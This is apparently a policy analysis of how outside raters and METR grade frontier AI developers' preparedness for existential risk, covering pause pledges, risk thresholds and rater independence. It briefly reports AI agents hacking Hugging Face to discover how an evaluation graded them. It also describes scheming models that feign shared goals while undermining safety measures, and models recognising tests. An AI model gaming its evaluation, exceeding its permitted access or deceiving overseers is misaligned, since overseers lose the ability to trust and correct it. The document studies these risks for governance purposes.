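After ten releases each, the total would be 117, nearly four times the starting total, even though no developer broke its rule. Williams and colleagues call this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" dynamic. A fixed limit of 12 per developer would have kept the total at or below 36.

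OpenAI's conditions would prevent this sequence, because OpenAI has to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to. The conditions would do less against a sudden drop in one developer's safeguards. Suppose that at the start C abandons most of its safeguards and its model's risk jumps from 10 to 40, which brings the total to 60. If A and B each moved to just under 40, both would still be more protective than C, but the total would approach 120. OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should rule this out. But that condition works only if OpenAI estimates the overall risk correctly, and OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase would be meaningful.

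Other industries also use relative standards, but seldom in this way. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This tends to raise the standard over time, because each improvement becomes part of the baseline for the next system. Under AI developers' clauses, the competitor with the weakest safeguards can instead lower the baseline for everyone. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

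### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic defends its 2026 change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says the world could become less safe as a result. Anthropic admits this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested no company could slow down alone without regulation.

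In the table above, if A withdrew its model after three releases, the total would fall from 54 to 37 at once. The withdrawal would make the world less safe only if it eventually raised the combined risk from B and C by more than 17. That might happen if A's customers and researchers moved to its competitors, or if B and C had depended on A's safety research. It is much less likely if A stops for a few months than if it quits permanently.

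Anthropic also has to assume that it is more careful than whoever would overtake it. This may be true, and Anthropic does lead FLI's index. But every leading developer can believe the same of itself, and Williams and colleagues warn that companies are prone to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'. If they all reason this way, none of them will pause. The argument also depends on competitors ignoring a pause. But if a leading developer gave up revenue because of a specific test result, and published the result, competitors and governments would have unusually strong evidence that the danger was real.

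The Future of Life Institute's reviewers reply that conditional promises help create the race that Anthropic fears. Under such promises, the institute writes, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". This gives each developer a reason to watch for the first competitor to cut corners. Williams and colleagues make the same point about marginal risk, arguing that if one developer lowers its safeguards, the others could quickly follow.

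For this reply to hold, the reviewers must assume that developers under pressure would use a clause that permits lower safeguards but doesn't require them. They must also assume that an unconditional promise would survive the same pressure. Anthropic's history suggests it wouldn't, because the company withdrew its promise before the situation it feared had occurred.

There is some evidence that developers follow one another's wording. Anthropic introduced its broad exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks with related clauses in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. The timing is only suggestive, because companies that signed the Seoul pledge were due to publish their frameworks by that February anyway.

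Anthropic's argument is strongest for misuse, when attackers already have an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. It is weakest for loss of control, the central danger in existential safety, because each additional unsafe model adds its own risk. A developer could therefore keep its promise to pause unconditional for loss of control and make it conditional for some kinds of misuse. To limit how far it could fall behind, it could also promise to pause alone for a fixed period, such as three months, while it presented its evidence to governments and competitors.

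### Calls for a joint slowdown

If all developers paused together, that would address the concern that competitors would carry on while one stopped. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has also said he would support a pause.

The Future of Life Institute describes these statements as heavily conditional. Several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to pause first. A single important company or government could therefore prevent the pause by refusing to join. The statements also do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide whether either had happened.

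In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence. Unlike a pause, a limit would let developers keep working below it, which might make it easier to accept. But Constantin reported that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

According to Stanciuc, Pachocki proposed perplexity as the shared metric. If a model typically gives the actual next word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is about 8. A better model that gives it a probability of 1 in 5 has a perplexity of about 5. Since lower numbers mean better prediction, an agreed limit would be a minimum, such as no model below 5.

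A developer could stay within a limit on perplexity alone while its models became much more capable, and possibly harder to control. Developers also improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model far better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting text.

Until developers agree on a measure, they cannot say where the first limit lies or which models have already passed it. They also have no agreed test of whether safeguards are adequate, and would need someone to judge whether a company had met that test. In 2023 Anthropic had answered such questions for itself. Its tests would trigger a pause, new containment measures would end it, and its own leaders would judge both. Competitors are unlikely to accept one another's leaders as judges, so a joint limit would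 need an outside body with access to each company's models and test results.

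## How far the raters' agreement is independent

The three raters, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, all work mainly from what developers publish. They also borrow from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be.

Suppose three raters each have a 1 in 5 chance of wrongly giving a well-prepared developer a low mark (the numbers are invented). If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 125. If the mistakes all come from the same document missing from their evidence, the chance is 1 in 5, and the second and third raters add no information. The real raters fall somewhere between these two cases.

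### What the raters share

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) depends most on SaferAI in its safety frameworks domain, where the four indicators are the four parts of SaferAI's assessment. FLI says that SaferAI also supplied the evidence behind its own ratings, and that FLI's staff used this evidence to prepare the grading sheets. If SaferAI had overlooked a passage in a framework, FLI's panel could easily have missed it too.

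FLI leaves the scoring to its panel, so the panel doesn't have to share SaferAI's opinion of the evidence. For the five developers that both assessed, the results were:

| | FLI panel on safety frameworks, July 2026 | SaferAI overall score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | C- | 21% |
| xAI | D | 16% |

The panel ranked the frameworks in nearly the same order as SaferAI but graded them much more generously. A B- means a good framework with room to improve, while 34% on SaferAI's scale is closer to "a few details" than to a structured approach. The panel also read newer versions of the frameworks, which may explain some of the difference. Because the panel scored separately, its grades are a second opinion on how harsh the marks should be. They are weaker evidence of which framework is better, since the same categories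 and evidence could easily produce the same order twice.

The existential safety grades belong to a different domain and don't use SaferAI's indicators. One of the domain's four indicators is a count of technical safety research, which FLI based on AI Lab Watch's list, adding newer papers and companies that the list left out. Given the shared list, it is unsurprising that FLI and AI Lab Watch both put Anthropic first for research, Google DeepMind second and OpenAI third.

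This borrowing can't explain the low grades, though. The panel placed those three companies above an F partly because of their research, so the shared evidence raised their grades.

The raters also know one another's ratings. Stelling and colleagues cite FLI's index, AI Lab Watch and SaferAI's earlier ratings as related work, and FLI says that Stein-Perlman's projects inspired its own. A rater who has seen two other low scores may find it easier to give a third. Stelling and colleagues reduce this problem by publishing a quotation and their reasoning for each score, so readers can check whether they were just following the others.

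The raters' reliance on public documents is a bigger weakness, because a developer with an excellent secret plan would get a low mark from all three. This matters less for claims about what the documents contain. Anyone can check, for example, that none of the twelve frameworks SaferAI's researchers scored gives a probability for the harm the developer would accept, so it hardly matters how many raters agree. But public documents are much weaker evidence that a developer is unprepared, and on that question three raters who all rely on them are not much better than one.

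### FLI's campaign against superintelligence

FLI is an advocate as well as a rater. In October 2025 it organised the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed the statement, and another is whether the company answered FLI's survey.

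Both indicators are among the ten in the information sharing domain, so they aren't part of the existential safety grade, but they could affect a company's overall grade. If every reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, getting full credit instead of none for endorsing the statement would add 0.4 points to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. That is small, but OpenAI missed a C+ in July 2026 by 0.02.

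The endorsement indicator is hard to defend as a measure of information sharing, because a company could publish everything it knows about the dangers of its models and still oppose a ban. FLI's index would be more credible without it.

FLI's views could affect the existential safety grades in less obvious ways, because its staff choose the indicators, gather the evidence and describe what each letter grade requires. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the July index, told Krishan (2026) in an interview for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that "corporate self-governance is just in itself inadequate". Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, said in the same article that only binding safety standards for everyone can ultimately work.

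People with these opinions can still gather evidence fairly, but they may read a company's promises less charitably. Nong told Krishan that Anthropic would now consider a pause only if its competitors did the same. Anthropic's policy is somewhat stronger, since it also promises a delay if the company has a clear lead. Nong gave the interview after the panel had finished grading, and the grading sheets cite the policy itself, so this description can't have lowered Anthropic's grade.

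FLI has several safeguards against its own bias. It applies the same search methods and standards of evidence to every company, and it prefers companies' own documents to secondhand accounts. It publishes the grading sheets, so a company can point out anything the staff missed. It gives reviewers background on the relevant laws but lets them decide how much weight to give those laws.

The most important safeguard is the independent panel. But FLI's conflict-of-interest rule covers reviewers' ties to companies, not their opinions about AI. Axios noted that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. David Krueger, for example, initiated a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

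However, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI signed that statement too, so these companies can't easily dismiss the panel as alarmist for taking seriously a danger their own leaders have publicly acknowledged. Jakub Pachocki's warning about the state of alignment research is also stronger evidence than another low grade from a worried outsider, because he is OpenAI's chief scientist and OpenAI has an interest in appearing well prepared.

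The other two raters are no less worried than FLI. SaferAI exists to improve the management of AI risk, and Stein-Perlman writes that he worries powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe. A rater who thought such a catastrophe far-fetched might still agree that no developer has published a credible plan for controlling superhuman AI, but would deny that developers need one yet. The raters' shared outlook therefore affects how serious they consider the lack of a plan more than whether they find that one is lacking.

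### Mistral's reply

Mistral, which came last in the July index, objected to FLI's method, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. Mistral argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need. It also said that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on those companies' power.

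Mistral is right that outsiders can study an open model more thoroughly, and FLI gives the company credit for this. But the controls one customer adds don't protect against someone else who downloads the same model and doesn't add them.

The grades also don't consistently separate open developers from closed ones. xAI, which Krishan classes as closed, got an F on existential safety as well. Overall, it ranked below Alibaba Cloud, which publishes the weights of many of its models. Mistral could improve its grade without closing its models, for example by publishing a safety framework and answering FLI's survey.

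### AI Lab Watch's scores

Stein-Perlman scored seven developers in seven categories. The table shows the scores in percent as of 13 July 2025. The last column gives the highest score among Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek.

| | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 |
| Preventing scheming | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
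| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 |
| Preventing misuse | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 28 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 |

A developer scores well on risk assessment by testing whether its models have dangerous abilities, or how close they are to having them, and by measuring in experiments how much the models help people cause harm. It scores well on planning by preparing for the possibility that such abilities arrive soon and that making AI safe turns out to be hard. Each category's weight reflects its current importance for safety and how well the criteria capture it.

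Two categories, scheming and extreme security, set especially high standards. A scheming AI pretends to share its developer's goals while undermining safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wants developers that can't reliably prevent this to prepare to catch some scheming models and to deploy potential schemers safely. Extreme security requires that, by the time AI greatly speeds up research, developers can protect model weights and code even from a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable hacking organisations.

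AI Lab Watch's categories closest to existential safety are scheming, extreme security and planning, which together have 39% of the weight. On these three alone, Google DeepMind would score about 10%, Anthropic 5% and OpenAI 1%. These scores exclude the research category that overlaps with FLI's count, so they support the low grades even without that shared evidence, though they still rely on public information.

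The two raters disagreed about which developer was least bad. In July 2025, FLI's panel graded Anthropic slightly above Google DeepMind on existential safety, while Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind nearly twice Anthropic's score for planning. This disagreement makes their shared verdict that every developer plans poorly a little more convincing, because the raters were clearly not copying each other's marks.

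The exact percentages deserve less trust. On AI Lab Watch (2025), Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and adds, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." One commenter on the announcement called it silly to base a score on guesswork. But another rater would have to judge very differently to give a good mark to a developer that scored 3% for preventing scheming.

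The more serious limitation is that the last update was on 15 September 2025, before Anthropic published its safety goals with target dates and Meta published its tests for loss of control. Those two documents would probably raise some scores, especially Meta's, which was 0% for planning.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has reviewed some of the evidence that developers don't publish. In its recent reviews of Anthropic, it has checked whether the company's arguments about the danger from its current models are sound. METR doesn't grade companies or their long-term plans.

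Anthropic made those arguments in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight claims. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects its behaviour in general. It expects its safeguards to prevent most of the catastrophes that could still occur. It admits that it could be wrong on several points, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes.

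In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions.

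Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

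FLI asks companies, among other things, to show that they would notice a misaligned system. On this evidence, Anthropic can't yet do so, though it shares the highest grade in the index. Jurkovic and colleagues therefore support a low existential safety grade for Anthropic, even though they agree that the present risk is low.

The review also bears on whether developers get lower grades because their good practices are secret. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider relying on public documents would have been too generous in this case, though it covers only one practice at one company.

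METR has also reviewed Anthropic's argument, made in a February report, that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR saw some unpublished material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. Stein-Perlman (2025) made a similar criticism in *AI Lab Watch*, arguing that companies' reports on their model evaluations mostly don't support their claims.

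By the autumn METR had much better access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff could now use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. One reviewer in FLI's July report criticised Anthropic for having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Part of that criticism is now out of date.

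After reviewing unpublished data and a private version of the August report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. A safety framework's if-then rules only work if the developer recognises when a model has crossed a threshold, and raters who read only the framework can't tell whether the developer would.

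A rater with better access to a company may rely on evidence that readers can't check. Anthropic gave up its veto but kept the right to redact unpublished information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust. Researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw the evidence were themselves unsure how to interpret it. SaferAI's assessment covers much less of what a company does, but anyone can check a score against the published framework.

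### Assessments of several developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind of review with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed misalignment risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The four companies compete fiercely, so their participation suggests that commercial secrecy doesn't rule out reviews across the industry.

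Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley assessed the same four developers in April 2026 against a set of high-priority practices for general-purpose AI, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The companies followed these practices to varying degrees, and the researchers called for stronger documentation and controls in areas such as assessing risk and managing models after release.

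The Berkeley researchers' findings give the low grades only modest support. They assessed leading developers against a different set of practices and found shortcomings, but eWEEK reports no mark for existential safety or risk tolerance. A developer could do fairly well on documentation and post-release management and still have no plan for superhuman AI.

Neither METR's pilot nor the Berkeley assessment covered xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, which received all but one of the Fs on existential safety in July 2026. There is much less outside evidence about these five companies, and the panel had mostly public information about them, plus Z.ai's answers to the survey. An inspector with access to their internal systems might find that they are better prepared than their publications show, or that the public evidence made them look better than they are, as METR found with Anthropic's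 monitoring.

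## Why no developer scores higher

Sixteen companies got low marks even though they differ widely in wealth, home country and attitude to risk. Five explanations are plausible, and each predicts a different pattern in the evidence.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Nobody has invented the methods yet | Every developer fails the criteria that need new science, and some do well on the rest |
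| Raters borrowed their standard from mature industries and set it too high | The same raters give low marks for almost everything |
| Developers have good plans that they don't publish | Open companies score well, and outsiders with inside access find better practice than the public documents suggest |
| Competition and legal exposure punish firm promises | Promises that could cost a company time or money are vague, while cheap ones are firm |
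| Developers think they don't need such plans yet | Companies that expect superhuman AI soon plan thoroughly, and only the doubters don't |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the remedy depends on which ones are. Public pressure won't help a developer that lacks a method, nor will more research help if the developer is unwilling to act.

### Methods that nobody has yet

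Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI developers have both an adoption problem, in which good practices exist but companies don't use them, and an innovation problem, in which nobody has developed the practices they need. The peer ceiling, the score a developer would get by copying every best practice, is 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk officers and auditors for decades, and AI developers can copy those roles. Among safeguards, the best score for protecting model weights, where developers can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, is 74%, while the best score for preventing misuse is 40%.

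Even the highest grades are low, which could mean that the methods are missing or that every company has neglected the matter. Looking at what the science can currently supply is a better test of whether the methods are missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the stages of risk management and sorts the unsolved problems into three types: those on which scientists haven't reached a consensus, those where AI fits badly with established risk management, and those where people broadly know what to do but don't do it well.

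The paper lists 30 problems in planning for, identifying, analysing and evaluating risk. Fourteen are problems of bad fit, ten are implementation failures, and only six come from a lack of scientific consensus. Five of those six concern risk analysis, which supports the innovation explanation for that area. This support isn't fully independent, though, because three of the paper's 29 authors work at SaferAI and another, Robert Trager, sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel.

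AI developers' existential safety plans lack the kind of risk analysis used in nuclear power. Nuclear engineers use a fault tree to work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and an event tree to work forwards from one failure to its possible outcomes. In an invented example, a cooling pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking each year, and the main and backup pumps each fail 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the yearly chance of losing all cooling this way is 1 in 10 million.

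The engineers can do this because they have records of how often pipes and pumps fail. Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control. Many AI safeguards are also too new to have a track record in real use. Evaluations measure what a model can do, which is only part of the risk, and small changes in a test's wording can change the result. A developer could ask experts for estimates where data are missing, but researchers have done little work on how far to trust such estimates for advanced AI.

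Methods for estimating misuse are further along. Ziosi and colleagues describe one that researchers have already applied to nine cybersecurity risk models. The researchers choose a typical attack, break it into steps, estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, and then use test scores to estimate how much AI would help. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year, each success costs the victim $200,000, and a model would raise the success rate from 5% to 8%. The model would add 30 successful attacks and $6 million in damage a year. These numbers are invented, and real estimates would have wide margins of error, but a developer could compare them with a stated tolerance.

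None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI's researchers scored gives a probability for this kind of harm either. The method is recent, which is a reasonable excuse for frameworks from early 2025 but a weaker one for later versions. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was still asking Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable or quantitative thresholds.

### What a developer could write today

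Developers could close many of the gaps without new science. Nine of the twelve scored 0% on having an executive risk officer, and ten scored 0% on having a management committee on risk. All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, which they could do in one sentence. Microsoft and Amazon have had large corporate governance departments for years, yet scored only 24% and 22% on governance.

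Some developers have removed provisions they had already put in writing, so they can't have lacked the method for them. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind named three councils that would review its decisions. In version 3.0 it replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". OpenAI's first framework described a team effort to look for new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found that no developer now scores above 10% on searching for unknown risks.

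A developer can state a useful limit without probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues mention the aviation goal that no single failure should cause loss of life. An AI developer could similarly promise that no single failed safeguard would let a model copy itself to outside computers. The EU's code of practice also accepts estimates in words, such as describing an event as "unlikely" and its impact as "high".

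| What the developer would write | Possible today? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The outcomes it won't accept, in words | Yes | Meta scored 75% for this |
| Who decides whether a model goes ahead | Yes | Six developers scored 75% for their decision procedures |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | Yes | Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's risk analysis, though it can still redact |
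| A rough likelihood for each kind of harm, in words | Yes | Cohere rates the likelihood of harms from low to very high |
| A probability range for harm from cyberattacks | Probably | Researchers have applied a numerical method to nine risk models |
| A well-supported upper limit on the chance of an alignment failure | No | There are no accident data, and a model may recognise the tests |

A developer that did everything in the first four rows would still score low on risk tolerance, because most of those marks require numbers. But if it also published a basic strategy for keeping control, it would have a good case for a C from FLI, because FLI's description of a C allows for few measurable safeguards. Missing methods can therefore explain why no developer has an A on existential safety, but not why none has a C.

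### A standard from older industries

The raters give high marks in some areas, so the low grades for existential safety aren't simply the result of too high a standard. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and a B for governance, along with its D+ for existential safety. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 100% for stating how often it will test its models, and OpenAI 90% for describing how it draws out a model's full abilities before judging them.

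The complaint is fairer when it comes to risk tolerance. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing at no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. SaferAI's criteria require each AI developer to set its own limit, which is harder and gives the company a decision that a public body makes in aviation.

A developer that thought society should set the limit could have asked regulators or the public what they would accept. SaferAI's researchers found almost no sign of this in the twelve frameworks, and the developers have not set a limit themselves.

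FLI also underestimates how hard some of its requests are. It presents its advice as ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". It asks OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely, which is mostly a matter of scheduling. But it also asks Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Ziosi and colleagues list tying such criteria to actual harms as an open problem, so Anthropic would need to do research as well as redraft its policy.

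### Plans that developers keep private

Undisclosed plans probably don't explain the low grades. If they did, the most open companies should score well. In the July 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B+, a B- and a B- for information sharing, but only a D+, a D+ and a D for existential safety. This is a rough test, but these companies publish a great deal, so it is unlikely that all three are hiding a strategy much better than the ones they have described.

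Secrecy could explain more of the grades at the bottom of the table. The six companies with an F on existential safety all got a D+ or lower for information sharing. Z.ai says it has an unpublished strategy, which outsiders can't grade. Axios reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond to FLI's survey, where they could easily have described any plans they had.

The little inside evidence we have is unfavorable to developers. METR found Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence had suggested. Ziosi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that companies may largely lack rules for deciding when to use a new model internally. Such rules matter for preventing loss of control because companies often use their most capable models before anyone else can.

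### Promises that could cost something

The developers' wording is firmest where a promise restricts them little. Nine of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but none scored above 50% for promising to stop if its safeguards fall short. Describing a procedure leaves a company's leaders free to decide either way.

xAI's thresholds are an even clearer case. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. In August xAI published the final framework without them. It may have concluded that the thresholds were badly chosen, but a company under competitive pressure would have done the same thing.

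Politicians add to this pressure. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Many people inside the companies would like to ease the pressure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees of the leading Western developers asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Their request suggests they doubted that their own employers could easily slow down alone.

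Developers also have a legal reason to keep their commitments vague. A company that writes "we may consider pausing" takes less legal risk than one that writes "we will pause". Lawsuits over broken promises are a likelier reason for this caution than fines, because they could cost much more. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. That is a trivial sum for the largest developers, and the law took effect only in January 2026, after most of them had written the frameworks in SaferAI's study.

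Competition fits both the hedged promises to pause and the firm promises made by companies with weaker models, such as Naver. It explains the absence of risk officers and audits less well, because a risk officer costs a company one salary and doesn't slow it down unless the officer finds something to object to.

### Is it too early to plan for superintelligence?

Some researchers think it would be a mistake to plan around superintelligence now. The best known are Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team that studies AI agents, and Sayash Kapoor. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that policy should aim at resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They warned that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. "Normal"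 describes how they expect AI to affect society, and they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

They acknowledge in their latest statements that they could be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that the view holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own work AI now does, Narayanan denied that the chart implied superintelligence was anywhere close.

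Narayanan argues that AI can do every task in a process without running the whole process. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people, and it is unclear how much their customers have gained. In Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation was still at 0%. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task. This would slow AI research but also give people many chances to notice and correct a problem.

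The computer scientist Cal Newport is more dismissive. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he says that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible, and that scaling up language models alone won't be nearly enough. If he is right, a detailed plan for controlling such machines would be mostly guesswork, and a company might do more good by securing the agents it already has.

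The developers can't reasonably defend their lack of a plan by saying that the technology is far off, because they themselves forecast such systems within years. Anthropic and OpenAI both think that AI could be doing a significant share of their research by early 2028. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", a term for runaway AI progress (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*).

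Riemer and Peter think Altman is wrong, and companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, makes this point about METR's estimate of AI progress at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with coding, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. Narayanan would add that faster gains on benchmarks needn't mean faster progress on what matters.

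Planning makes sense even if the forecasts turn out to be wrong. A company that assigns even a 10% chance to building superhuman AI within three years has good reason to plan for it, much as a homeowner insures against a fire that probably won't happen. If a company's leaders privately think the chance is negligible, they should correct their public statements. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Someone can doubt that AI will advance quickly and still think developers need to prepare for where it is heading.

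Researchers disagree more deeply about what kind of preparation would work. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that controlling AI systems is enough to limit the risk even if nobody has aligned them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how, in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded in an evaluation. Many AI safety researchers see such incidents mainly as a crisis for alignment, while Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that view and the cybersecurity community's. Either way, a developer needs to explain how it will stop its agents from doing this again.

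The two sides also disagree less than they seem to about what developers should do next. Narayanan agrees that people could lose control if AI research became a fully closed loop, with no human involvement, and considers that loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence. He also welcomed a statement by OpenAI that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI could turn that statement into a plan without knowing what superintelligence will look like, by stating which decisions people will keep, what evidence of safety it would require, and who would judge that evidence.

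Doubts about superintelligence may explain why some developers have no plan. Mistral, whose leaders play down existential risks, got an F. But doubts can't explain why the plans of Anthropic and OpenAI are so weak. Both publicly expect dramatic progress within two years, yet neither got more than a D+.

### A test that everyone fails

It is tempting to dismiss a test that every developer fails, because the test may simply have been too hard.

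FLI says its absolute grades are meant to allow every developer to score low. Similarly, an inspector who tests twelve wells for arsenic should be able to report that all twelve are unsafe. If the inspector had to pass the cleanest well, people might drink from it and fall ill.

A failing grade is strong evidence that a developer is badly prepared only if most well-prepared developers would pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 50% chance of being badly prepared, and that a test fails 95% of badly prepared developers. If the test also fails 20% of well-prepared developers, a fail raises the chance that the developer is badly prepared to about 83%. If it instead fails 90% of well-prepared developers, a fail raises that chance only to about 51%.

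In SaferAI's study, all twelve developers scored 0% for giving a full numerical risk tolerance in every risk area. For loss of control, even a careful developer would have struggled to support such a number, so that zero is weak evidence of how careful each company is. All twelve also scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Any of them could have made that promise, so this zero is a fair criticism of them all.

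## How large differences between developers fit with low marks for all

Developers with similarly poor grades for existential safety differ widely in other respects. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) graded developers in six domains. It gave Anthropic grades from B- to B+ in four of them and gave Mistral an F in five.

### The six domains compared

| | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
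|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
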